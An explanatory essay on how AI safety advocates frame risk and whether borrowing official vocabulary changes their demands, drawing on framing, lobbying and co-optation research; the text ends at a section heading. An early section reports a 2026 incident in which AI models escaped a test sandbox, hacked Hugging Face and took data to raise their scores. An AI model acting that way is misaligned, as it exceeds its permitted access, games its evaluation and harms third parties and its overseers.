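# How AI safety advocates frame their case, and the risk of adopting official vocabulary

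## What is framing, and who is trying to frame AI risk?

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments and AI developers to guard against severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Advocates include researchers, lawyers, lobbyists and street protesters. They disagree about policy and also about vocabulary, including whether to speak of extinction or security, whether to ask for a pause or for "pacing", and whether the subject is superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks) or frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The incumbents, meaning the governments, agencies and companies that already hold power over AI policy, have their own terms. An advocate who adopts their vocabulary may get a hearing sooner, but may also end up asking for something different from what they originally wanted.

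Communication scholars call such choices framing. The definition used here comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993). To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular reading. A full frame defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy, though a text may do only some of this. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news. Journalists who used it presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

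A frame's omissions matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain; the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. When the experimenters instead described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose it. Entman also cautions that people interpret texts through beliefs they already hold, so finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone.

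### One incident, three descriptions

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a July 2026 test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software. OpenAI had confined the models to an environment with limited access to an internal service for downloading approved software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to enter other OpenAI systems and reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, so they broke in and took information that raised their scores. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible.

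OpenAI first described this as a security event. In the part of its statement that Common Dreams quoted, the company called it "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Under this framing, the problem is that models can now hack very well, and the remedy is better defence. Accordingly, OpenAI said it was sharing its findings to help defenders understand what had happened. The quoted passage contains hardly any moral judgement.

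Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, framed the problem as a bad product from a careless manufacturer. His suit, as summarised in The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, describes a "reckless, unacceptably risky product". Among other things, he wants the court to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe and from selling it without warnings. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, gave Booth a similar diagnosis in engineering terms. She said that sandboxes, the software enclosures in which developers test models, are "notoriously insecure", and that one connected to a download service was never truly sealed. By contrast, operators of nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

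Others saw a loss of control. In *Control Failure*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that the main lesson was "our inability to control AI" rather than the model's hacking skill. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed the most demanding remedy. In *AI models' loss of human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment*, he called the incident a warning shot "to not make them smarter" and thought that heeding it would probably require global collaboration.

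So each description naturally suggests a remedy, though the two don't always match. Uthmeier's product suit also asks the court to bar OpenAI from developing any new model without safety guardrails approved by a third party, which is close to what some people worried about extinction want. Members of Congress who accepted the lost-control description proposed far less than Soares did. Their AI Kill Switch Act, covered in the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026), would require companies to build a single access point for shutting down their AI.

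In the disease experiment, "200 saved" and "400 dead" are equally true, but the claim that "humans lost control" in this incident could be false. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the evidence does not yet support it. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports their argument that the agents were still working on the tasks they had been given, that humans could intervene, and that there is little sign the agents had persistent goals of their own. They think weak containment calls for stronger security, and that the case for slowing development becomes much stronger only if models start to defeat serious attempts to control them. Petra Molnar, a lawyer at York University, told the same newspaper that companies describe a system as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, but as a tool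 that some customer misused when the harm is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering". A frame can therefore be factually wrong, and even an accurate one can be self-serving.

### Emphasis, word and demand

Arguments about whether advocates should "reframe" often run three different acts together.

One kind of framing is a change of emphasis. The advocate keeps her own terms and asks for the same thing, but leads with a different part of what she believes. For example, she might discuss attacks on hospitals first and human extinction later. If both parts are true and she hides neither, the choice mainly affects how persuasive she is.

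Another is to borrow somebody else's vocabulary. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, does this openly. Its *Campaign Statement* says that protection from superintelligence "must be a national security priority", which is the language of defence ministries. But on its page about its American work, ControlAI still asks for a global prohibition, and it declines to support measures, such as moratoriums on data centres, that it thinks do not address the extinction risk. Advocates can also do the reverse and remove specialist terms. The National (2026) reported that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI cyber capabilities, rewrote OpenAI's July statement "without cybersecurity jargon".

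The last is a change of demand, as when someone who wanted a ban asks for incident reports instead. An organisation can change its demands without changing its vocabulary, so the words it uses most are poor evidence of what it wants.

The acts are distinct, but one can lead to another, as an essay written for AI safety researchers before ChatGPT existed shows. *Reframing the AI Risk* argues that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) sounded like science fiction to outsiders and damaged the standing of anyone who took it seriously. The essay proposes talking about software integrity instead, on the grounds that AI models are badly understood programs and nobody should put an unaudited program in charge of critical infrastructure. It holds that a good frame must be honest, respectable to act on, and likely to make people behave more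 safely. But it concedes that the software frame would not decisively address what it regards as the real issue, the experiments that AI companies run on large models in-house. Because the borrowed vocabulary suits deployed products better than laboratory experiments, a campaign that used only that vocabulary would gradually come to demand less without anyone having decided that it should.

The essay proposes that advocates first win acceptance for the software argument, and so widen the Overton window (the range of proposals that mainstream politics treats as respectable), and only then bring up systems that act like agents. One reader objected that machine-learning researchers would see through the new terms and conclude that the AGI worriers were now "getting sneaky and using euphemisms". Another thought the software argument gave a false picture, because developers do not program today's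 models line by line and do not fully understand what training produces.

Refusing the accepted term is also risky. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, notes that a speaker who avoids a standard term may lose credibility or fail to make sense to the audience. He also describes how narrow respectable debate can get. Before the 1991 war with Iraq, American elites debated whether to go to war immediately or to try sanctions first and probably go to war later. Journalists did not treat critics who wanted negotiation as news, and politicians felt no pressure to add a third option.

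### The groups and what they want

Some organisations follow an insider strategy, working mainly through expertise and private access. Their audience is the policy subsystem, the fairly stable set of officials, experts and groups that handles one policy area from day to day. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, needed OpenAI's cooperation to review what its agents had done inside the company's own environment. Apollo Research tests models for deception. The Institute for Security and Technology ran tabletop exercises in 2025 on a loss of control at an AI company, and reports in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. LawAI, a legal think tank, works on statutes. Its director of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, complained to Booth that California and New York require companies to report an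 incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

These groups want governments to have disclosure rules that cover near misses and the capacity to respond to an emergency. They want access, monitoring and effective containment from developers. They also use alarming language. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, spoke of "loss of control" after the July incident as readily as any campaigner. They differ from campaigners mainly in the size of the remedy they propose.

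A second set of groups speaks openly of extinction and wants AI development stopped or paused. ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", and wants governments to make sure that nobody builds it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, wants an internationally coordinated halt or strict regulation, with an "off switch" to enforce it, according to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), a comparison of manifestos from rival camps. PauseAI, a protest movement, campaigns for a treaty that would pause the training of the most powerful general systems until developers can show that they are safe. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risk, used its newsletter *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) to press Washington for "a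 verifiable pause". It also puts pressure on companies through an index in which independent experts grade nine of them on safety. In the summer 2026 edition, the industry was weakest on existential safety.

How bluntly a group talks about AI risk is a separate choice from whether it works through public protest or directly with lawmakers. ControlAI, for example, talks about extinction and does much of its work in private briefings for lawmakers, with results that a later section examines.

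The third set of groups thinks that talk of superintelligence is itself the problem. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy organisation, makes the fullest case in a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to reasoning that treats superintelligence as inevitable, puts numbers on guesses, and multiplies even a small chance of extinction by so many future people that no present injustice seems as important. They add that this reasoning suits companies, which can look responsible by funding research on distant catastrophe while avoiding liability for what their products do now.

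That last point is a reasonable objection to research grants but a much weaker one to a ban, which would take away the product that the leading companies are racing to build. The charge of fatalism also fails against supporters of a ban, who evidently think that humans can decline to build the technology. The worry about attention is harder to answer, because legislators have limited time and Entman's account predicts that a frame centred on extinction will push discrimination and working conditions out of view.

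AlgorithmWatch wants governments to enforce accountability and protect rights. It is also developing tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, which examine whom a system might harm and how. AI Now, based in New York, pushes for binding rules and limits on the power of large technology companies. Data & Society, also in New York, studies how automated systems affect workers and communities, and argues that they should have a say in how institutions assess AI. All three want developers to be held accountable for the systems they have already put into use.

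### From the pause letter to the lawsuits

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The leading companies did not meet the demand. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

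For the next three years officials often dismissed such warnings as hypothetical or alarmist, Fortune (2026) reported after the Hugging Face attack, and some security experts came to think that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make policymakers act. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. FLI welcomed it as a step in the right direction. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI all called for slower development, and the US government adopted "super intelligence" as an official term with its own meaning.

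On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. He dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI had used the phrase "cyber incident" in July, but its spokesman now adopted the safety researchers' word "misaligned", replying that the company had worked hard to address "misaligned model activity".

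## How does wording affect access to policymakers?

A state attorney general can sue a company over its products or conduct, and both Uthmeier and Bonta described the Hugging Face attack in terms that a court can act on. Neither can negotiate a treaty on superintelligence, and if they had called the attack a step towards human extinction, they would have been describing a problem that their offices have almost no power to solve. Political scientists use "venue" to mean an institution with authority to decide on an issue, such as a ministry, a parliament or a court, and some of their best-known work on framing is about why an issue ends up in one venue rather than another.

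### From description to venue

The standard account comes from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose 1993 book traced nine policy issues, often over fifty years or more. *The Two Faces of Framing* (Baumgartner and Mahoney, 2007) summarises the argument and extends it to the European Union.

Almost any proposal touches several subjects. A rule on transporting live animals, for example, concerns animal welfare, transport, public health and business competitiveness. Within the EU, it also raises the question of whether European or national institutions should decide. Officials and lobbyists usually focus on one or two of these aspects, and Baumgartner and Jones call the resulting shared understanding a "policy image". If everyone sees the animal rule as a transport matter, the transport ministry will draft it, the transport committee will examine it, and the officials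 and hauliers who already meet every week will form the policy subsystem. An animal welfare group will have little influence on them, however well it argues, because they aren't responsible for animal welfare.

The group's best move is to find an institution that is responsible for the issue as the group frames it. If a public health committee comes to see the rule as a question of disease, it has a reason to claim part of the decision. It then calls vets and epidemiologists to its hearings, they reinforce that view of the rule, and other institutions may become interested too. Because of this feedback, a policy can stay the same for decades and then change quickly. Officials also watch one another, and are more likely to attend to a neglected aspect of an issue once their colleagues do.

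No advocate controls this process. Baumgartner and Mahoney give the example of an EU directive on opening up the market in services. It had many implications, but critics turned the debate towards "Polish plumbers" and other cheap labour. Baumgartner and Mahoney doubt that lobbying skill can explain why that image won, arguing that politics would have little structure if lobbyists were that effective.

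Policymakers' powers can also shape the words they use. Uthmeier may have called OpenAI's system a reckless product because a state attorney general can use product and consumer law. An AI safety group's wording therefore partly determines which decision-makers it reaches, and each can provide only some remedies. A cybersecurity agency can help companies contain their models, and a court can restrict what they sell, but a worldwide ban needs legislatures and foreign ministries. A group that talks only about insecure software may get many meetings, but only with people who have no power to grant a ban.

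Even in the right venue, officials reject some arguments. Paul Sabatier, an American political scientist, developed the best-known theory of why in the late 1980s. He thought that the people active in a subsystem, including officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists, form advocacy coalitions around shared beliefs. The deepest beliefs concern basic values, such as how to weigh liberty against equality. Next come "policy core" beliefs about the subject, such as how serious the problem is, what causes it and whether government or the market should deal with it. The outermost beliefs concern details, such as reporting thresholds and budgets. Coalitions revise the details fairly readily, but they rarely revise their policy core and tend to discount evidence against it, so large changes usually follow a shock from outside the subsystem.

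On this theory, advocates who reframe a proposal can persuade an official to accept different details, or show him that the proposal fits what he already believes. They probably won't change his mind about whether the state should hold back American AI companies. An official who thinks it shouldn't might agree to stricter containment of models if it is presented as a security measure, but still refuse a pause however it is presented.

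Research on lobbying in Washington fits parts of this picture. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008) identified 2,221 advocates on 98 issues, about 40 per cent of whom were government officials. It found very few neutral decision-makers, although much of the earlier literature on lobbying had portrayed officials as fairly neutral targets of persuasion. The lobbyists' core arguments were also stable. *Washington* (Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), a conference paper from the same project, quotes an industry representative on steel tariffs ("We believe in the free market") and his opponent from a labour union ("These are good paying jobs at stake"). The researchers thought that an environmental lobbyist who considers nuclear reactors dangerous would gladly add an argument about their cost but would never drop the one about danger.

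### What officials want in return

In the 1970s the British political scientist Wyn Grant popularised the distinction between insider groups, which officials consult regularly, and outsider groups, which cannot gain that access or do not want it. Later researchers often treat access as an exchange. Pieter Bouwen argued in 2002 that EU institutions give access to lobbyists who supply information the institutions need but lack.

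Some of that information is technical. Christine Mahoney interviewed 82 lobbyists in Brussels, and several told her they could make detailed arguments to the European Commission, which drafts EU laws and employs specialists, but needed something shorter, with "a local hook", for the European Parliament. Elected politicians, and often officials, also want to know how much support a proposal has. The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* reports a study of 56 EU issues, based on 37 interviews with Commission officials, 148 with interest representatives and 818 media articles. Citizen groups had more influence than business groups over which issues reached the agenda. The article attributes this to citizen groups providing credible information about what the public wanted, while businesses tended to offer only expertise.

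Finally, officials want proposals they can use. In the Washington study, 48 per cent of the sides that wanted to change a policy drafted legislative language, compared with 23 per cent of those defending existing policy. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff compared this sort of help to a subsidy in 2006. In their account, lobbyists mostly give information and labour to legislators who already agree with them, so that those legislators can do more. Bernhagen, Duer and Marshall similarly argue that in the EU, even relevant information may achieve nothing when decision-makers are hostile.

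The idea of a subsidy helps to explain why policymakers find it easier to deal with a group that speaks the subsystem's language, since the group has already done some of their staff's work. For example, an aide to a congressional committee on cybersecurity might receive memos from two groups about the Hugging Face attack. The first group asks Congress to make AI companies report near misses as well as disasters. The aide can guess which existing law to amend, which agency would receive the reports and who would object. The second group asks for an international "off switch" for AI development. Before the aide can brief her boss, she has to work out what that means in law, which committee has jurisdiction and whether the idea will make him look foolish.

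However, the memos differ in what they ask for as well as in how they are written, and so do the requests of real groups. A group with a modest demand will usually describe it in familiar words, so if such groups get more meetings, the reason may be the demand rather than the wording. People who talk to officials every week also pick up official vocabulary (and risk co-optation), so insiders' use of it does not show that it helped them gain access.

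Groups also don't have to choose between private access and public pressure. In Washington, the sides that wanted change did more of both than the sides defending existing policy. Eighty-five per cent of them contacted ordinary members of Congress or their staff, against 73 per cent of the defenders, and they were almost twice as likely to try to mobilise the general public (22 per cent against 12). Defenders could often just wait. Baumgartner and colleagues found that one of the best single predictors of success was whether a side was defending existing policy. AI safety groups mostly want new rules, so they start at a disadvantage whatever vocabulary they use.

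### How often Washington changes its terms

Advocates who recommend reframing can point to famous successes, such as when opponents of abortion got much of America to say "partial birth abortion" instead of "intact dilation and extraction". Supporters of abortion rights never regained the advantage they lost. Because researchers who pick famous cases will find that framing works, Baumgartner and colleagues wanted to know how often reframing succeeds on an ordinary issue.

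The researchers sampled lobbying organisations from the reports they must file by law, giving the most active ones the greatest chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to what social workers could charge for visits to nursing facilities. Between 1999 and 2002, the team interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials about the arguments on each side. Eighteen to 24 months after the first interviews, they went back to one person per issue and checked documents and news coverage to see whether a new frame had emerged.

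The debate was reframed on four issues, or 4 per cent of the sample. On three of them, a new argument joined the old ones. Shops, for instance, began to argue that untaxed internet sales were unfair to them, in a debate that had previously weighed objections to new taxes against cities' and states' need for revenue. The only complete reframing concerned an old tax on telephone bills. Phone companies had been pressing Congress to abolish it, but when the economy weakened, legislators became reluctant to give up $5 billion a year. The need for revenue then dominated what discussion remained, a change that owed more to the downturn than to how anyone worded their arguments.

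Policy changed much more often than framing did, on 30 per cent of the issues within about two years and 40 per cent within four. Most of these changes therefore happened without a new frame, and Berry and colleagues concluded that reframing and policy change were unrelated.

Researchers suggest several reasons why reframing is so rare. Opponents notice the attempt and fight it. Coalition partners have to negotiate a new message. Organisations have already spent money on experts and evidence that suit the old argument. Lobbyists also risk their reputations, because a congressional aide who has persuaded her boss with one argument will not want to hear six months later that the issue is really about something else. Even presidents struggle to reframe an issue. When George W. Bush's plan for private Social Security accounts became unpopular, the White House began to call them "personal" accounts,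 but the new term never caught on.

Lobbyists often found it easier to wait for a sympathetic administration than to reword their proposals. Few of the lobbyists interviewed in Bill Clinton's last year as president were working on tax cuts, and none were trying to redescribe tax cuts to please his administration. When George W. Bush took office, business lobbyists brought out a large number of tax proposals.

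The 4 per cent figure is the share of issues on which a new frame emerged. It does not show how often attempts at reframing succeed, because the researchers did not know how many groups had tried. If advocates attempted it on only ten issues, four successes would be a good record. A two-year study would also probably have missed a gradual change, such as the way the idea that courts condemn innocent people came to dominate American debate about the death penalty. Most important for AI, the team studied issues that were already well under way. Berry and colleagues stress that their research does not cover initial framing, when officials have yet to decide what an issue is about.

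Sudden events can reopen that question. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, lobbyists in Washington rushed to connect their causes to national security. A trade group for makers of road signs asked for federal money, arguing that better signs would prevent traffic jams after a terrorist attack. That argument was absurd, but other groups succeeded in attaching proposals they had already been working on to the new security laws. The episode suggests that borrowed vocabulary works best when officials urgently want proposals that serve a new priority and the proposal plausibly does so.

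### Tailoring the message in Brussels

Advocates who cannot change how everyone sees an issue can still describe it differently to different people. Of the 82 Brussels lobbyists in Mahoney's sample, 34 per cent said they did this. One, from a trade association lobbying on chemicals rules, talked to Green politicians about testing the most dangerous substances first and to the left about jobs. An environmental group on the other side also tailored its case, giving the socialists figures on workers' health.

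The other 66 per cent used the same arguments with everyone. Some dealt with only one institution and had no reason to vary their arguments, while others feared looking manipulative. An industry lobbyist who stressed different points to two departments always copied both in so that each would see all his arguments. The figures rest on what lobbyists said about themselves, and several were defensive about tailoring, so the true share who tailored their arguments may be higher.

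Klüver, Mahoney and Opper studied the same choice on a larger scale in *Framing in context*, using data on more than 3,000 interest groups in 44 debates over EU policy. They expected a group's frame to depend on what kind of group it was and on which Commission department was drafting the proposal. An oil company may seem insincere if it argues like an environmental charity, but it can still discuss emissions more when the environment department is drafting the proposal. Data of this kind can show how groups adapt to officials, but not whether adapting makes officials more willing to listen.

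Boräng and Naurin, political scientists at the University of Gothenburg, came closer to answering that question by comparing how lobbyists and European Commission officials framed the same proposals. They used 144 interviews with both groups, covering 55 proposals from 2008 to 2010, to measure how often an official's frame matched a lobbyist's. They argue that civil society groups are more likely to achieve a match when many interests are involved, because narrow self-interest is then harder to defend, and that businesses are more likely to achieve one as media coverage grows. At one level of coverage, their model estimated a 46 per cent chance of a match for civil society groups and 13 per cent for businesses.

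A match could arise in at least three ways: the lobbyist persuaded the official, the lobbyist copied the official's language in the hope of a better hearing, or both thought the same thing from the start. The study is observational, so a match doesn't show whether an advocate would benefit from changing her own words. The same caution applies to the study in The Loop, which measured influence partly by whether a group's preferences matched the eventual agenda and partly by asking groups how influential they thought they were.

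EUROPP's *Framing and lobbying success* (2018) summarises research which found that how well a group's frame works depends heavily on what its allies do, so that organisations on the same side of an issue are "essentially a community of fate". If that holds for AI, a think tank that says "security" in every meeting will gain less from it while its allies are protesting about extinction, and the think tank's wording will likewise weaken the protesters' message.

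None of these studies varied the wording while keeping the group and its demand the same, so they cannot show whether wording itself brings access.

### The pitch to both parties

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI safety advocates could once be the first to frame AI for policymakers, but no longer can. His February 2025 essay, *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, says that in 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. Safety advocates brought them leading experts, who explained AI and warned of its risks. Because few officials had formed a view, advocates could also tailor their argument to the listener, stressing national security to conservatives and control of big technology companies to liberals. Leicht credits this approach with some large successes, above all the British prime minister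 Rishi Sunak's decisions to found an AI Safety Institute and hold an international safety summit.

He thinks two things ended it. Politicians learned more about AI and overestimated how much they knew, so they had less use for a neutral briefing. AI safety also came to be seen as technology regulation from the Biden years. A Republican who hears a clever security argument now wonders whether this is what the other side wanted last year, and his staff can quickly look up who supported SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. One reader of the essay added a precedent from the American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who favoured a ban had relied on their expertise, and lost much of their authority when equally qualified scientists contradicted them.

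Leicht's account fits the Washington research. In 2023 advocates were framing the issue for the first time, a stage Berry and colleagues could not study, and by 2025 they were trying to reframe it, which Berry and colleagues found to be rare. Leicht expects renaming "AI safety" to "AI security" to fail for much the same reasons. If the head of an AI security group asks Congress for the same limits on open-source models that he asked for last year as head of an AI safety group, people will recognise him. Leicht concedes that the new name might catch on after some years, but thinks advocates don't have that long.

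He thinks a new name helps only when it marks a real change of agenda, and he asks which of their 2023 recommendations advocates would give up. To regain access, they would then have to change what they ask for. Another of his readers agreed that security is not simply safety under a new name. This reader wrote that safety is about the harm we might do to others, while security is about the harm that might come to us, and that only the latter concern will now get governments to cooperate. A commenter on *AI safety policy won't go on like this*, a reply to Leicht, accepted that the extinction message was "unsexy" but still preferred it because survival was what they cared about.

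Wording is only part of the problem Leicht describes. Voters tell pollsters they support AI safety rules but do not consider them a priority. Republicans see the cause as Democratic, though Democrats have not adopted it. The parties can make quiet deals only on cheap policies, and many of the movement's demands are expensive. Leicht also warns against easy victories, such as broad state AI bills or alliances with environmentalists against data centres, because he thinks they would make the cause look more partisan.

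This is one informed observer's judgement. Leicht did not count meetings or votes, and the 2024 election brought in an administration hostile to regulation that might have shut safety advocates out even if they had no reputation. He acknowledged that a serious loss of control could change the politics, but thought it unwise to wait for one. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommended using quiet periods to draft regulations for that moment, much as the tax lobbyists had waited for Bush.

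The Hugging Face attack led both Uthmeier, a Republican, and Bonta, a Democrat, to sue. Both used the ordinary language of product safety and corporate misconduct. That language may have made it easier for politicians of either party to act, or almost any language might have worked after an attack on that scale.

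## How can borrowed language change what a movement asks for?

Leicht wants AI safety advocates to decide which of their old demands to give up. But a movement can also lose a demand without deciding to, and scholars of older causes partly blame official language. They describe several ways this can happen. Advocates may start to think in the official terms. Those terms may offer no way to express what they want. Allies and the public may hear only the part of the demand that fits the official terms. The institution may also adopt the movement's words and claim that it has already dealt with the problem.

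### A year among nuclear strategists

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) is the best-known account of how an advocate's own thinking changed. Carol Cohn, a social scientist who opposed American nuclear policy, attended a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984. She then spent a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, where she went to lectures, argued with analysts and interviewed graduate students. She liked many of the strategists and wanted to know how such decent people could talk so calmly about nuclear war.

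They called human deaths "collateral damage" and the destruction of cities "countervalue attacks". Cohn at first resolved to question them in ordinary English, but the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however well informed her questions were. When she switched to terms like "escalation dominance", they gave her long, detailed answers. This was an informal version of the test that the lobbying studies lacked, though she may also have known more about the subject by then.

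Once people listened to her, she found it harder to say what she believed, and then harder to keep it in mind. She could discuss nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn. She would get excited about a new strategic argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first. A day or two later, she would be appalled that she had looked for a military reason, as though the moral ones were not enough.

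Cohn thinks the trouble goes deeper than euphemism. She quotes an article about a world in which every missile carries a single warhead. Destroying a missile in its silo takes about two warheads, so an attacker uses up two missiles for each one he destroys, and the article concludes that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". If each missile carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five, and striking first looks attractive. The arithmetic is correct and helps show which weapons make a crisis more dangerous, but it counts only missiles. The country that "ends up" better off may have just suffered a thousand nuclear explosions. Saying "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" would not change the calculation. Someone who argues in these terms can easily ask for better missiles but has trouble asking for their abolition.

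One person's account of her own mind is limited evidence, though hers had some corroboration. Other newcomers told her that they too had stopped hearing the language, and nearly everyone she watched, hawk or dove, enjoyed speaking it. But more than her vocabulary changed that year. She spent her days with likeable people who took nuclear deterrence for granted, and her lecturers name-dropped presidents. Any of this might have dulled her horror, as might simply getting used to a frightening subject. She also doesn't report that she ended up wanting something different. She later wrote an attack on the strategists' way of talking, so a speaker can evidently notice the narrowing and resist it.

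Her study therefore makes the process believable but doesn't show how common it is. Later researchers have done little to find out. *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2023) says her article is often cited but has led to little further analysis.

Cohn doubted that fluency in the official language brings much influence. She suspected that strategic reasoning mostly served to justify decisions taken for other reasons. If so, advocates who master it will win arguments without affecting those decisions. She still thought the language worth learning, but admitted she had no solution to the dilemma that advocates are ignored if they refuse to use it and may start to think like the people they oppose if they adopt it.

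### Demands that don't fit

Borrowed language can limit what advocates ask for even when their beliefs don't change. Among the strategists Cohn studied, anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. The nearest respectable term was "strategic stability", which referred to a balance in the numbers and types of weapons. To stay respectable, an advocate of peace had to ask for that balance instead or say nothing.

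Court rulings can limit a movement's language in the same way. *Resonance and Radicalism* (Ferree, 2003) compares abortion politics in the United States and Germany. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the US Supreme Court based the right to an early abortion on privacy, which meant that the state had to leave the woman alone but did not have to help her. In *Maher v. Roe* (1977) the court expressed sympathy for poor women who could not afford an abortion but said that the Constitution did not provide a remedy "for every social and economic ill".

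In 1975 the West German constitutional court started from the opposite principle, that the state had to protect the fetus. But it also held that a woman's circumstances could make it intolerable to insist that she continue the pregnancy. German advocates could therefore easily talk about women's social needs and the state's duty to help, but they had much more trouble claiming a plain right to choose. Each demand was respectable in one country and awkward in the other, so the difficulty came from the legal language rather than the demand itself.

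In 2012, Adrian Smith and Rob Raven, who study how clean technologies spread, distinguished two ways to support them. Supporters of solar power can "fit and conform" by making it cheap and reliable enough to compete under the existing rules, or "stretch and transform" by changing the rules, for example by taxing pollution or redesigning the grid. Smith and Raven were writing about technologies, so applying their distinction to political demands is only an analogy.

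A demand that AI companies test their models more thoroughly can fit into existing product regulation. But good test scores would not satisfy a group that wants nobody to build superintelligence, and they may make its demand look unnecessary.

### What the newspapers stopped reporting

Ferree calls a frame "resonant" when the frame and a country's established legal and political ideas support each other, and "radical" when they conflict. She used data on 2,618 articles about abortion that two American and two German newspapers published between 1970 and 1994. Coders had recorded the arguments of everyone quoted, and she looked at the speakers who favoured abortion rights or took no side.

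Before 1977, about half of the American women in this group argued that women or the poor needed protection, compared with about 40 per cent of the German women. After the court rulings, the Americans made such arguments less often and the Germans much more often. Among feminist organisations, American speakers made 28 protection arguments per 100 statements and German speakers made 62, although both talked about women's autonomy at similar rates (77 and 71). The German figures come from only 17 speakers.

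Some American abortion-rights advocates knew they were giving up directness when they adopted softer language. A spokeswoman for the National Organization for Women said in 1997 that the group avoided the term "pro-choice", which she considered a euphemism, but had used similar language for a while.

Journalists decided whom to quote, so the figures cannot show how much advocates changed their arguments and how much editors changed their sources. Either way, readers heard less about poverty and state help. Resonance can win over policymakers and the public, and the privacy argument underpinned legal abortion in America until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022. Ferree does not call resonance a mistake, but she argues that someone loses out, usually the people whose needs the accepted argument omits. Some advocates therefore choose to stay radical, hoping to change the accepted argument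 in the long run.

### When the institution says it has already acted

The sociologist Philip Selznick made "co-optation" a standard term with his 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency set up to develop a poor region of the American South. He used it to describe how an organisation absorbs outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to head off a threat. The TVA said it worked with the "grass roots". In farming, this largely meant agricultural colleges and an established farm lobby, and Selznick found that they pulled the TVA's programme towards better-off farmers.

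Powerful outsiders can change the institution that absorbs them. Selznick distinguished this from formal co-optation, in which outsiders get a visible role and share the blame but have little real power. Weak movements have more reason to fear the formal kind. Historians have since re-examined his case, and *Power Plays* emphasises conflict and "ruthless domination" in the agency's early years. In a talk on the fiftieth anniversary of his book, reprinted in *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and Lancaster, 2015), Selznick still warned that co-optation could compromise too many of an organisation's goals.

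Later writers extended the idea from people to words. In 1996 the EU launched "gender mainstreaming", the policy of considering equality between women and men in everything it did. Stratigaki (2005), in *Gender Mainstreaming vs Positive Action*, argues that the policy largely became an excuse for neutralising positive action (measures that directly favour women), since special measures could seem unnecessary if equality was already part of every policy.

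*The Co-optation of Gender Concepts in EU policies* (Stratigaki, 2003) describes how managers at the European Commission wanted to end its separate equality programmes because gender mainstreaming was now in wide use. They failed, partly because a new commissioner had put a former head of the European Women's Lobby in charge of preparing the next programme. Stratigaki notes that it is hard to organise against an institution that uses what looks like your own claim.

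### From "sharing" to flexible work

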